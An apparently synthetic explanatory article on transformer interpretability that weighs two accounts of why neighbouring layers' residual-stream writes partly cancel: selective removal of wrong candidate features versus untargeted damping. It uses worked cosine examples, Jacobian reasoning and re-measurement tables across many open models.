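# Do later layers of a neural network remove particular features, or damp everything earlier layers write?

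## What does a layer write, and how can a later layer undo it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and then computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer changes a token's numbers by adding other numbers to them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that, in five of seven families of openly released models, what one layer adds partly cancels what the previous layer added.

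Researchers disagree about why this happens. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features of a token and that the next layer, which has more of the context, removes the ones that do not fit. They say they did not test this. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue instead that the next layer shrinks, on average, whatever it takes in, and does not single out what the previous layer added. Both accounts rely on the same few components.

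### The residual stream

For each token the network keeps one running vector, the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model from Meta on which Patrawala and colleagues did most of their work, it has 4,096 numbers. The stream begins as the token's embedding, an entry from a table with one vector for each item in the vocabulary. Every layer then updates it in two steps, first with an attention block and then with a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If xₗ is the stream at one token before layer l, aₗ the attention block's output and mₗ the MLP's output, the update is:

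```
x′ₗ  = xₗ + aₗ
xₗ₊₁ = x′ₗ + mₗ
```

A vector that a block adds in this way is its write, or contribution, and the write of the whole layer is the sum cₗ = aₗ + mₗ. "Reading" is shorthand too: a block reads the stream when it takes the stream as input to its computation. (A few models, Pythia among them, run the two blocks in parallel, so that the MLP reads xₗ and not x′ₗ.)

The residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. No layer multiplies or replaces the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate.

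A transformer layer can't overwrite an old value with a new one, as an ordinary computer program can, so a vector v that layer 3 wrote is still a term in the sum at layer 30. A later layer can remove v only by writing −v, or remove a third of it by writing −v/3.

A later layer can also fail to respond to v without removing it. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to see how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up. Where that product is near zero, v has no direct effect on the later layer, but it stays in the stream, where any other layer can still use it.

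### Attention, normalisation and the MLP

Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vector of every token up to that point, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token's stream to another's.

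The MLP applies the same function to each token separately, without access to the other tokens. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) describes this in its summary of the architecture. If the word "bank" appears in a sentence about a river, the MLP at "bank" can respond to the river only if an attention head, in the same layer or an earlier one, has already copied information about it into the residual stream at "bank". Removing a feature based on context therefore requires attention, but the attention can happen in an earlier layer than the removal.

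Before either block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. The common version, RMSNorm, computes

```
z = √n · w ⊙ x′ / ‖x′‖
```

where n is the number of dimensions, ‖x′‖ is the length of the stream vector, and w holds one learned multiplier per coordinate (⊙ means coordinate by coordinate). Only the block's input passes through this step; the stream itself keeps its size. Two consequences matter for measuring cancellation. If x′ doubles in length without changing direction, z stays the same, so the part of a write that lies along the stream itself is invisible to the block. Dam and Gopalakrishnan leave that part out of their local measurements for this reason. And a write counts for less as the stream grows: a vector of length 5 is half the length of a stream of length 10 and a tenth the length of one of length 50. But this dilution applies the same factor to everything in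 the stream, and erases nothing from it.

The MLP contains thousands of neurons. In the older, ungated design, each neuron has an input weight vector and an output weight vector. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the normalised stream, passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and adds its output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. The weights fix the direction of what the neuron adds, and only the amount changes from token to token. An active neuron of this kind adds more of the direction it detected if its output vector points the same way as its input vector, and subtracts that direction if the two point opposite ways.

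Most of the models in this debate use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has three weight vectors instead of two:

```
m(x′) = Σₖ φ(gₖ·z) (uₖ·z) dₖ
```

Neuron k computes two numbers from the normalised stream, one with its gate weight gₖ and one with its linear input weight uₖ. It passes the gate number through the activation function φ, multiplies the result by the other number, and writes its output weight dₖ scaled by the product. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an example in which uₖ stands for "the next word is *review*" and gₖ for "the next word is a verb". The neuron then acts strongly on *review* only where the model predicts a verb. It strengthens *review* there if dₖ points along uₖ and removes it if dₖ points against uₖ. A single gated neuron could therefore, in principle, remove a feature in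 one context and leave it in place in another.

The Llama and OLMo families use SiLU for φ, and Gemma uses the similar GELU. Both return roughly their input when it is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative. A gate is closed when gₖ·z is zero or below. SiLU and GELU are slightly negative for negative inputs (−0.278 and −0.170 at the lowest), so a closed gate still lets a little through with the sign reversed, whereas with ReLU it would shut the neuron off completely.

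### Features as directions

To tell whether a layer removes a wrong candidate, we need some idea of how a vector represents one. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a property of the text, such as "this is a financial institution", corresponds to a fixed direction in the stream, and that the stream is approximately a sum of such directions, each with its own strength. A direction that represents a property is called a feature. A feature need not line up with any single coordinate, because layers read and write through matrices, and rotating the whole space, matrices included, would not change the model's behaviour.

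The assumption that features are linear directions is convenient but may not always hold. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the claim that some concepts have linear directions. They also list counterexamples to the claim that all do, including features that interact nonlinearly. Models may also hold many more features than the stream has dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. This is possible because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine (defined below) typically within about 0.02 of zero. Since they are not exactly perpendicular, subtracting one feature slightly shifts the readings of others, including those that were correct.

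Projection and cosine similarity both measure how a write b relates to another write a. The projection of b on a is the dot product a·b divided by the length of a. It measures how much of b lies along a, and it is negative when that part of b points opposite to a. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the writes. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

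A two-dimensional stream is enough to illustrate both. Let the first dimension represent the river sense of "bank" and the second the financial sense. One layer writes (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and the next writes (0, −2). The sum is (4, 1), so the river sense is unchanged and the financial sense has lost two thirds of its strength. The dot product of the two writes is 4 × 0 + 3 × (−2) = −6. Dividing by 5 gives a projection of −1.2, so the later write removes 1.2 of the 5 units, or 24%, along the direction of the earlier write. Dividing again by the later write's length of 2 gives a cosine of −0.6.

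The cosine alone can mislead about how much a later layer removes. If the later layer had written (0, −4), the cosine would still be −0.6, but the sum would be (4, −1), because the layer would have pushed the financial sense past zero. If the stream had a third dimension for some unrelated property and the later layer wrote (0, −2, 4), it would remove as much of the financial sense as the original (0, −2) did, and the projection would still be −1.2. The cosine, however, would weaken to −0.27, because most of the later write would go to the unrelated property. A later layer can therefore remove a sizeable share of a feature even when the cosine is only mildly negative.

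### Ablations, probes and sparse dictionaries

Researchers have four main tools for finding out what a write contains and what it does.

An ablation removes or replaces part of the network's activity, such as what one layer writes, to measure how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the average activity over many texts, or the activity from a different text. If the output doesn't change, the network may still have been using that part, since other components can carry the same information or make up for the loss.

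A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also running a causal test, such as subtracting the probe's direction from the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

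A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true list.

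A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of describing the vector at one place in the network. It therefore links what the MLP writes to what it read.

### From adding to clearing

For some years, the usual account was that layers only add to the stream. Dar and colleagues describe each layer as taking in the hidden state (their term for the stream's content) and adding information to it, an idea they trace to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. This account fits studies of factual recall, in which successive layers gradually enrich the representation of a name with facts about what it refers to. According to Patrawala and colleagues, it predicts that the writes of two layers will have a cosine near zero when the layers contribute separate content and a positive cosine when they reinforce each other, and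 that clearly negative cosines will be rare.

Elhage and colleagues had already given scarce space in the stream as a reason to expect some deletion. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, and they have to pass their results through the stream to about as many neurons in later layers. The researchers suggested that some neurons and attention heads might therefore do a kind of "memory management", reading what other layers had put into the stream and writing the negative of it to free the space.

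Elhage and colleagues had only slight evidence for this, which they called hints. Some neurons had output weights that pointed almost directly against their input weights. Some heads attended mostly to their own token and had weights that turned much of what they read into its negative. The paper's main analyses covered only models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Weights alone also show only what a component would do when active, not when it is active or whether the deletion helps. In a footnote, they left open whether such components clear space generically or delete information conditionally, "operating only in some cases".

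## How exactly do selective removal and uniform correction differ?

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. They call this explanation the propose-and-reject hypothesis and introduce it after their experiments, as a framework that would tie the results together.

Their example is the token "202" in the number "1,808,202". A layer might write three features there: "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The next layer could then use the preceding digits and commas to subtract "hundred" and "thousand", leaving "million" untouched.

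Several of their findings fit this picture. Attention and MLP blocks both take part in the cancellation. It becomes more frequent later in a text, where tokens have more context before them. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which they connect with the enrichment of features. On average, it affects only what the layer directly before wrote. However, they did not test the hypothesis, and they call it a conceptual framework without formalization.

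The number example is hypothetical too. "202" is first on their list of the tokens on which neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B oppose each other most often, but probably few of its occurrences were part of a seven-digit number. The list comes from 100 generated essays, memos and letters, in which "Jul" and "Today" each occur exactly 100 times. That suggests every document had a date line at the top, where "202" would be the start of a year such as 2024.

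Which of the three candidates is right also depends on what the features stand for. "Million" is right if they stand for the size of the whole number, but "hundred" is right if they stand for the size of the token's own digits, two hundred and two. "Right" can only mean "best supported by the text so far", because at "202" the model has no access to the text that follows, and one more comma and three more digits would put the number above a billion.

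### Three hypotheses

Patrawala and colleagues ask whether the next layer corrects the whole previous write uniformly or targets specific components of it. Evidence against uniform correction is not necessarily evidence for propose-and-reject, because a layer can also treat features unequally for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. This report introduces the three-way division below and the worked example after it; neither Patrawala and colleagues nor Dam and Gopalakrishnan draw that division.

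Suppose the earlier layer writes feature i with strength sᵢ, and the next layer's write has a component δᵢ along the same direction. The survival of the feature is the share of its strength that remains afterwards:

```
ρᵢ = (sᵢ + δᵢ) / sᵢ
```

A survival of 1 means that the next layer left the feature as it was, and 0 means that it removed the feature completely. Above 1 it strengthened the feature, and below 0 it pushed the feature past zero. The three hypotheses differ in what survival depends on:

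- Uniform attenuation: at a given token, every feature has the same survival, somewhere between 0 and 1.
- Untargeted damping: survival differs from feature to feature, but a given feature survives equally well, on average, where it is wrong and where it is right.
- Selective removal: a given feature has low survival in contexts where it is wrong and a survival near 1 in contexts where it is right.

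Neither side of the debate claims that the attenuation is strictly uniform. Dam and Gopalakrishnan argue that the next layer shrinks whatever it reads, but they mean this as an average over directions. In the ten gated models they examined, the MLP amplifies between 22% and 38% of directions and shrinks the rest, some almost to nothing. The two sides disagree about whether the damping is untargeted or selectively removes particular features, and evidence that a layer scales directions unequally doesn't settle that question.

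### Five features and one cosine

In this example, a layer writes five features, f₁ to f₅, at right angles to each other and each with strength 1, so its write has length √5, or about 2.24. The next layer's write has the same length.

In the uniform case, the next layer subtracts 0.2 from each of the five features, and the rest of its write is in unrelated directions. The dot product of the two writes is 5 × (−0.2) = −1. Dividing by the product of their lengths, √5 × √5 = 5, gives a cosine of −0.2.

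In the selective case, f₁ is wrong, and the next layer subtracts all of f₁ and nothing from the other four features. The dot product is again −1 and the cosine again −0.2. The projection onto the earlier write doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both the next layer removes a fifth of the earlier write's length.

The reason is that the cosine contains only an average. For two writes of equal length it is

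```
cos(a, b) = −Σ sᵢ² (1 − ρᵢ) / Σ sᵢ²
```

which is minus the average share removed, with each feature weighted by the square of its strength. Any pattern with the same average gives the same cosine. The next layer could delete f₁ and f₂ and double f₃, for example, and the cosine would still be −0.2. Projecting the next layer's write on each of the five features separately does tell these cases apart. The results are −0.2 five times in the uniform case, and −1 followed by four zeros in the selective case.

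The formula can also be used to estimate how much rejection a measured cosine allows. If one layer wrote "hundred", "thousand" and "million" in equal parts and the next layer deleted two of them, the cosine between the two writes would be about −0.67, assuming they had equal length. Patrawala and colleagues report an average of about −0.2. Under the same assumptions, rejected candidates could make up only about a fifth of the squared length of a typical write, unless the next layer also strengthens other parts of that write.

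Even five separate projections are not enough, because they come from a single context. Suppose that the next layer always deletes f₁, whatever the text says. In a context where f₁ happens to be wrong, this fixed rule has the same effect as selective removal. The two come apart in a second context, where f₁ is right and f₂ is wrong. The survival of the five features is then:

```
                       Context A: f₁ wrong    Context B: f₂ wrong
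                       f₁  f₂  f₃  f₄  f₅     f₁  f₂  f₃  f₄  f₅
Uniform attenuation    0.8 0.8 0.8 0.8 0.8    0.8 0.8 0.8 0.8 0.8
Untargeted damping     0   1   1   1   1      0   1   1   1   1
Selective removal      0   1   1   1   1      1   0   1   1   1
```

All six patterns give a cosine of −0.2. In context B, the fixed rule deletes a correct feature and keeps the incorrect one.

Testing more contexts only helps if the comparison stays within one feature. Suppose f₁ is wrong in nine contexts out of ten and the other four features are always right. A layer that always deletes f₁ isn't selecting by context, because it deletes f₁ even in the one context where f₁ is right. Yet it removes every wrong feature and keeps 40 of the 41 right ones. Pooled over all features, survival is 0% for wrong features and about 98% for right ones, which looks like almost perfect selection. Always deleting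 f₁ may well improve the model's predictions on average, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a layer selects by context either.

We can therefore measure selectivity as a feature's survival where it is right minus its survival where it is wrong. In the example, this difference is 0 for f₁ under the first two hypotheses and 1 under selective removal. Real layers could fall anywhere in between. A layer that kept 70% of a feature where it was right and 40% where it was wrong would damp the feature in both cases, but selectively, removing more of it where it was wrong. A layer might also do this for only some features.

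### What each hypothesis predicts

The table applies the example to measurements that researchers have made or could make. It assumes that the next layer responds to each of the five features separately and subtracts an amount proportional to how much of that feature is present.

| Measurement | Uniform attenuation | Untargeted damping | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two writes | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
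| Amount subtracted when the earlier write doubles | Doubles | Doubles | Doubles |
| Jacobian eigenvalues along the five features | −0.2 for all five | −1 for one, 0 for four | −1 for one, 0 for four |
| Survival of each feature in one context | 80% for all five | 0% for one, 100% for four | 0% for the wrong one, 100% for the right ones |
| Survival of f₁ where it is right and where it is wrong | 80% and 80% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

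Only the last row separates untargeted damping from selective removal.

The scaling row is the same throughout because a layer that removes a fixed share of an earlier layer's write, whether a fifth of everything or all of one feature, removes twice as much when that write doubles. A scaling experiment can show that the next layer responds to the earlier write. If the next layer subtracted the same amount regardless of its input, doubling the earlier write would not change the amount removed.

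Scaling becomes more informative if the next layer also adds to some of the features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan separate what an MLP writes along the direction of the previous layer's write into two parts. Co-writing is what the MLP still writes there when they remove the previous write from its input, and damping is how much less it writes there because the previous write is present. When a layer does both, its effect can be selective even if its damping is not. Suppose it halves all five features in every context and independently writes 0.5 along each of the four that are right. Those four return to 1, and the wrong one ends up at 0.5. This is partial selective removal by the definition above, but the context affects only what the layer adds.

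In this mixed case, doubling the earlier write doubles the damping from 0.5 to 1 per feature, while the co-writing stays at 0.5. The total that the layer subtracts, minus what it adds, therefore rises sixfold, from 0.5 to 3, instead of doubling. The name "propose-and-reject" would be a little misleading here, since the layer would reinforce the right candidates while damping everything. A test that looked only for context-dependent subtraction would miss this mechanism.

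The Jacobian row refers to the layer Jacobian, the matrix that gives a layer's linear response to a small change in its input. If a direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, adding a small amount ε along it changes what the layer writes by λε along the same direction. As Patrawala and colleagues explain, λ = −1 means that the layer fully reverses the addition, a value near 0 means that it leaves the addition mostly alone, and a positive value means that it reinforces it. They found a mixture of strongly negative and positive values, which they correctly call inconsistent with uniform attenuation, but a fixed rule that always deletes f₁ would also produce unequal eigenvalues.

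An eigenvector may also be a blend of several features, such as half "thousand" and half "million", and its eigenvalue is then little help in working out whether either one survives. A Jacobian also doesn't measure survival directly, because it describes only the response to a change. In the mixed case, all five eigenvalues would be −0.5, as if the layer were uniform, even though the right features survive better than the wrong one.

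Dam and Gopalakrishnan use "singled out" to describe whole writes, rather than features within a write. They compare how strongly a layer damps the previous layer's write with how strongly it damps other vectors, such as the same layer's write at another token, and conclude that the previous write gets no special treatment. But the layer in the example could shrink every write it reads by a fifth on average and still take that fifth entirely from features that are wrong. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that a test for particular features "would need a feature dictionary".

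### Wrong by what standard?

To test the last row of the table, a researcher must decide where a feature is right and where it is wrong without relying on what the next layer removed. Otherwise the hypothesis is circular. If the researcher finds the directions that a layer subtracts most strongly and labels them rejected candidates, the layer rejects candidates by definition. Even a layer with random weights would pass this test, because it subtracts some directions more than others.

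The choice of cases can introduce a milder form of circularity. In their Jacobian analysis, Patrawala and colleagues compared pairs of layers whose writes clearly opposed each other with pairs whose cosine was near zero. But as Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out, the sign of the cosine depends, to a first approximation, on whether the Jacobian shrinks the earlier write, so choosing pairs with opposing writes selects Jacobians that shrink it. The difference between the two groups may then show only that some layers shrink earlier writes more at some tokens, not that they shrink wrong features more than others.

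The wording of the hypothesis leaves the standard open. In different places, Patrawala and colleagues have the next layer remove "inappropriate", "irrelevant", "incorrect" or "undesired" features. These are not the same. That 202 is an even number is correct, but in most texts it is irrelevant to what comes next. The most workable standard is probably the model's own task: a feature is harmful in a context if its presence makes the model's prediction worse there. ("Harmful" has nothing to do with dangerous content in this sense.)

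A model sometimes suppresses correct predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared before in the text. After "All's fair in love and", it would lower the score of a second "love", which helps "war". The head improves the model's predictions over a large sample of web text, but earlier researchers had found such heads consistently working against the correct answer on narrow tasks. Whether the suppressed content counts as harmful therefore depends on which texts are used to measure it, and a study needs to choose those in advance.

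*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) gives a less direct example, from multiple-choice questions. It tracks which answer option the attention heads in each layer favour. When the model's final answer is wrong, later layers override a correct choice from the middle of the network. The paper describes this more as a failure to settle on an answer than as a clean overwriting. The evidence comes from attention scores, so it doesn't show that a layer subtracted the right feature from the residual stream. It is still a reason not to assume that whatever disappears in later layers was a mistake.

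*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of models early in training, gives an example of an independent standard. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For a while, Pythia models tend to score the repeated name, "John", higher. At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model scores the correct name higher in only about 32% of cases.

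To find which attention heads cause the error, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of that model's 144 heads, one at a time, with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. They used an average because the output from a single sentence could have introduced another name, and the correct name might then have gained only because that new name weakened "John". They kept the 21 heads whose replacement made the correct name more probable and also improved its score against both the repeated name and an unrelated one. They ranked these heads on further prompts, fixed the set, and then tested it on prompts with new names and sentence patterns.

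The replacement moved the gap between the two names' scores towards the correct name by 0.80 in this model, and by 0.18 to 0.38 in the three others tested. On the stricter measure, which also includes the unrelated name, the improvement was clearly above zero in only two of the four models. So the heads were harmful, at least relative to the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin did not examine whether any later component removed what these heads wrote. In a separate analysis of the fully trained model, they identified the head that suppresses the repeated name. At the low point, that head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name and hardly lowered that name's score.

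They study whole attention heads on one task, and the suppressing head need not be in the next layer, so this is not a test of propose-and-reject. But the timing avoids a problem that such a test would have in a fully trained model. If the next layer already deletes a wrong candidate completely, removing the candidate beforehand changes nothing in later layers, and the candidate looks harmless. McDougall and colleagues describe a version of this, in which their head has nothing left to suppress once they ablate the components that copy a word. To measure the harm in a fully trained model, an experimenter would have to restore what the next layer subtracted and check whether the prediction gets worse.

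## Do neighbouring layers really write against each other?

Neighbouring layers do write against each other in most of the language models researchers have tested, though less strongly than the first report suggested. Patrawala and colleagues ran text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through models from seven families. They computed the cosine between the writes of each pair of layers at every token, then averaged it for each pair over about 100,000 tokens.

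In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had negative average cosines. The reported average was about −0.2, with a typical range of −0.3 to −0.15 and a low of −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote at right angles to each other or in similar directions. The cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and it appeared in models of different sizes, with and without instruction tuning.

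GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network's activity during training, may be the reason. Both GPT-2 and Phi-3 have dropout after the attention and MLP blocks.

An average of −0.2 could come from a few extreme cases, so the researchers also plotted the cosine for each token and each neighbouring pair of layers. The plot has a large peak near −0.2, a smaller one near +0.1 and a dip around −0.1. They therefore count any cosine of −0.1 or lower as cancellation. The plot pools layers as well as tokens, so the two peaks could arise because layers write against their predecessors at some tokens and not at others, or because some pairs of layers nearly always write against each other and other pairs rarely do.

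### Could unrelated writes look like this?

A cosine of −0.1 sounds small, but two unrelated vectors with 4,096 dimensions rarely reach it. Suppose that both writes are independent random vectors with no preferred direction, scaled to length 1. The squared coordinates of each vector sum to 1, so with d dimensions each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The cosine is a sum of d products, one per dimension. Each product averages zero and its square averages 1/d², which gives:

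```
variance of the cosine  =  d × 1/d²  =  1/d
standard deviation      =  1/√4096   =  1/64  ≈  0.016
```

The cutoff of −0.1 is then more than six standard deviations below zero.

But real writes are not spread evenly over all directions. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where cancellation is strongest, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variation in a layer's writes. Vectors that share a smaller space tend to have cosines further from zero by chance. Patrawala and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using the model's own writes, pairing a layer's write at one token with the next layer's write at a different token. These mismatched cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the average. Most of the cosines they count as cancellation are between −0.15 and −0.25, or roughly 4.5 to 7.5 standard deviations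 below it.

If the mismatched cosines follow a bell curve, only about one in 600 would fall below the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and for most kinds of token an average of 8 to 11 of them fall below the cutoff, which is too many for chance to plausibly explain.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cancellation depends on what the two layers write at the particular token. If one layer wrote the same vector at every token and the next layer always wrote its opposite, writes from different tokens would oppose each other too, but the mismatched pairs show that they hardly do.

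Both comparisons assume that neighbouring layers are independent. Patrawala and colleagues acknowledge that this is false by design, since the next layer reads a stream that contains the previous layer's write. Any layer that shrinks its input would fail these tests of independence, whether or not it picks out wrong features.

### When the cancellation appears in training

If the architecture alone caused the cancellation, it would be there before training. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each of three models, OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B. They used the same text throughout, a tutorial of about 500 tokens on the programming library PyTorch, and report that longer texts make little difference.

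In OLMo 7B, the checkpoint at 5% of training has no consistent pattern. At 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, negative cosines appear between neighbouring layers in the middle of the network. They later become more negative and spread to more layers. The two OLMo 2 models develop in the same way. In all three models, the pattern forms during pretraining, before any instruction tuning.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed four other training runs, and in three of them the average cosine turned negative at very different points. This happened after roughly 8 to 17 billion tokens in Pythia-160m, and after 33 to 64 billion in OLMo-1B. TinyLlama-1.1B took between 2.5 and 3 trillion, although a data-loading problem late in that run makes its timing less reliable. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the average was still positive after 5.1 trillion tokens, but it had fallen from +0.193 to +0.031.

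The models therefore learn this cancellation during training, and it isn't just a result of adding vectors together. But training could equally teach a layer to remove wrong candidates or to shrink its whole input, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation.

### Which tokens show it most

Differences between tokens might be more informative, because context is central to propose-and-reject. Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 long documents, 79,000 tokens in all, and counted how many of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers had a cosine below −0.1 at each token.

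A newline averaged 12.41 such pairs (standard error 0.10), and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.63 (0.23). Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation tended to have high counts, while topic words such as "community" and "therapy" tended to have low ones. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar split on the same text. The marker that opens every text had the lowest count in both models, zero in Llama and one in Gemma.

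The researchers attribute the difference to how much each token depends on context. A digit's value depends on the digits around it, and the model may gather information about the preceding text at a newline. "Sustainability" means much the same everywhere, and the opening marker has no context.

The lists contain several exceptions. "This" usually refers back to something in the text, but it averaged only 8.37, among the 50 lowest tokens. The word ending "ization" is also among the 50 lowest, at 8.23, although it depends on the preceding token much as part of a number does. "High" and "make" are among the 50 highest. Contextual dependency may still be part of the explanation, but the researchers sorted the tokens by inspection and did not measure how much each one depends on its context.

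Some entries also rest on less evidence than their frequency suggests. "Jul" averaged 14.00 and "system" 3.00, each across 100 occurrences with a standard error of zero. If these tokens belong to a header that all 100 documents share, each token's 100 occurrences amount to one observation.

Patrawala and colleagues counted cancelling pairs at different positions in 2,000 long WikiText documents. The count rose by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context, roughly a fifth of the difference in counts between a newline and "sustainability". Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the cosine itself changed only slightly. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged −0.133 over the first 192 tokens and −0.141 between tokens 1,024 and 2,048. The two results are compatible, because a small shift in many cosines can push some of them past a fixed cutoff.

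Propose-and-reject predicts more cancellation at later tokens, where there is more context. But a higher count there doesn't show which features the layer removed, and a layer that damped its whole input more strongly at those tokens would produce the same rise.

### Attention and MLP writes

Patrawala and colleagues measured attention writes and MLP writes separately. Attention writes in different layers tended to point in similar directions, but they opposed the previous layer's MLP write. MLP writes opposed both the attention and MLP writes of the previous layer, as well as the attention write of their own layer. The researchers conclude that attention and MLP blocks both take part in the cancelling, and that the MLPs do most of it.

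The opposition within a single layer is harder to reconcile with propose-and-reject. If a layer's MLP also writes against what its own attention block has just added, the hypothesis would have to include proposals and rejections between blocks in the same layer. A general tendency of MLPs to write against their input would explain the opposition both within and between layers, because the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it.

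The large role of the MLPs does not rule out selection by context, since attention may already have brought in the information they need.

### A smaller effect on re-measurement

In October 2026, Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the original measurement with the code released by Patrawala and colleagues, which processes about a million WikiText tokens. They averaged over 16 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, from layer 4 to layer 20, where most of the cancellation is found.

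The window average was −0.123 for the instruction-tuned version and −0.133 for the base version, both weaker than the original figure of about −0.2. The strongest pair, layers 11 and 12, reached −0.212 and −0.229, so the original figure fits the strongest pairs better than the average pair.

Over all 31 neighbouring pairs of the instruction-tuned version, the average was only −0.025. For it to be that high, the 15 pairs outside the window must average about +0.08, so on average they reinforce each other. This +0.08 is close to the smaller peak at +0.1 in the plot of individual cosines. The two peaks may therefore largely reflect two groups of layers, rather than layers that switch between correcting and not correcting from token to token.

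The smaller cosine also leaves less cancellation to explain. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the projection in the same model on a separate set of web documents and found that the next layer cancels, on balance, about an eighth of the length of the previous write. Patrawala and colleagues find it puzzling that a layer would write information that the next layer erases at once, since only one layer could then use it. If seven eighths of the write remains on average, most of it is still available to later layers, though individual features could still be erased completely.

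Cancellation also appears between layers two apart in some models. In ten models with gated MLPs, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found average cosines between −0.062 and +0.063 for these layers, and five were negative.

### Outlier dimensions and shared components

The cosine between two writes can be misleading when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, because it may mostly reflect those few, even over 4,096 dimensions. Language models often have such outlier dimensions, and some activations at the first token are orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere.

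A component that a layer writes at every token can also distort the cosine. Suppose one layer writes (2, 1) at half of all tokens and (2, −1) at the other half, while the next layer writes (2, −1) and (2, 1) at those same tokens. The raw cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so the layers appear to reinforce each other, but only because both write 2 in the first dimension at every token. Subtracting each layer's average write, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) against (0, −1) at the first half of the tokens and the reverse at the other half. The cosine between these remainders is −1.

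To deal with both problems, Dam and Gopalakrishnan use what they call a controlled cosine:

1. They leave out the first token of each text.
2. They set to zero the five dimensions in which the model's writes are largest on average.
3. They subtract from each write the average of that layer's writes over all tokens.

They fixed these steps before measuring, and mostly found the same five dimensions when they checked other documents. The table gives their results for sixteen models on sixteen educational web pages, each cut to 192 tokens. The first two columns of numbers are averages over a window from about one eighth to five eighths of each model's depth. The last column covers all pairs of neighbouring layers.

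| Model | MLP | Raw, window | Controlled, window | Controlled, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gated | −0.181 | −0.222 | −0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gated | −0.172 | −0.184 | −0.079 |
| OLMo-1B | Gated | −0.168 | −0.170 | −0.115 |
| Pythia-160m | Ungated | −0.105 | −0.155 | −0.159 |
| Gemma-2B | Gated | −0.015 | −0.145 | −0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gated | −0.118 | −0.127 | −0.043 |
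| Phi-3-mini | Gated | +0.083 | −0.052 | +0.015 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gated | −0.031 | −0.041 | +0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | Gated | −0.026 | −0.035 | +0.014 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Gated | −0.024 | −0.029 | +0.020 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Gated, mixture of experts | +0.063 | +0.031 | +0.091 |
| ProSparse-7B | Gated, ReLU | −0.218 | +0.055 | −0.008 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | Gated, ReLU | +0.089 | +0.073 | +0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | Ungated | +0.188 | +0.091 | +0.154 |
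| GPT-2 | Ungated | +0.220 | +0.148 | +0.202 |
| OPT-1.3B | Ungated | +0.225 | +0.212 | +0.255 |

The controlled measure shows cancellation within the window in ten of the sixteen models. The choice of text seems to matter little, since every model's controlled cosine kept the same sign on sixteen WikiText articles.

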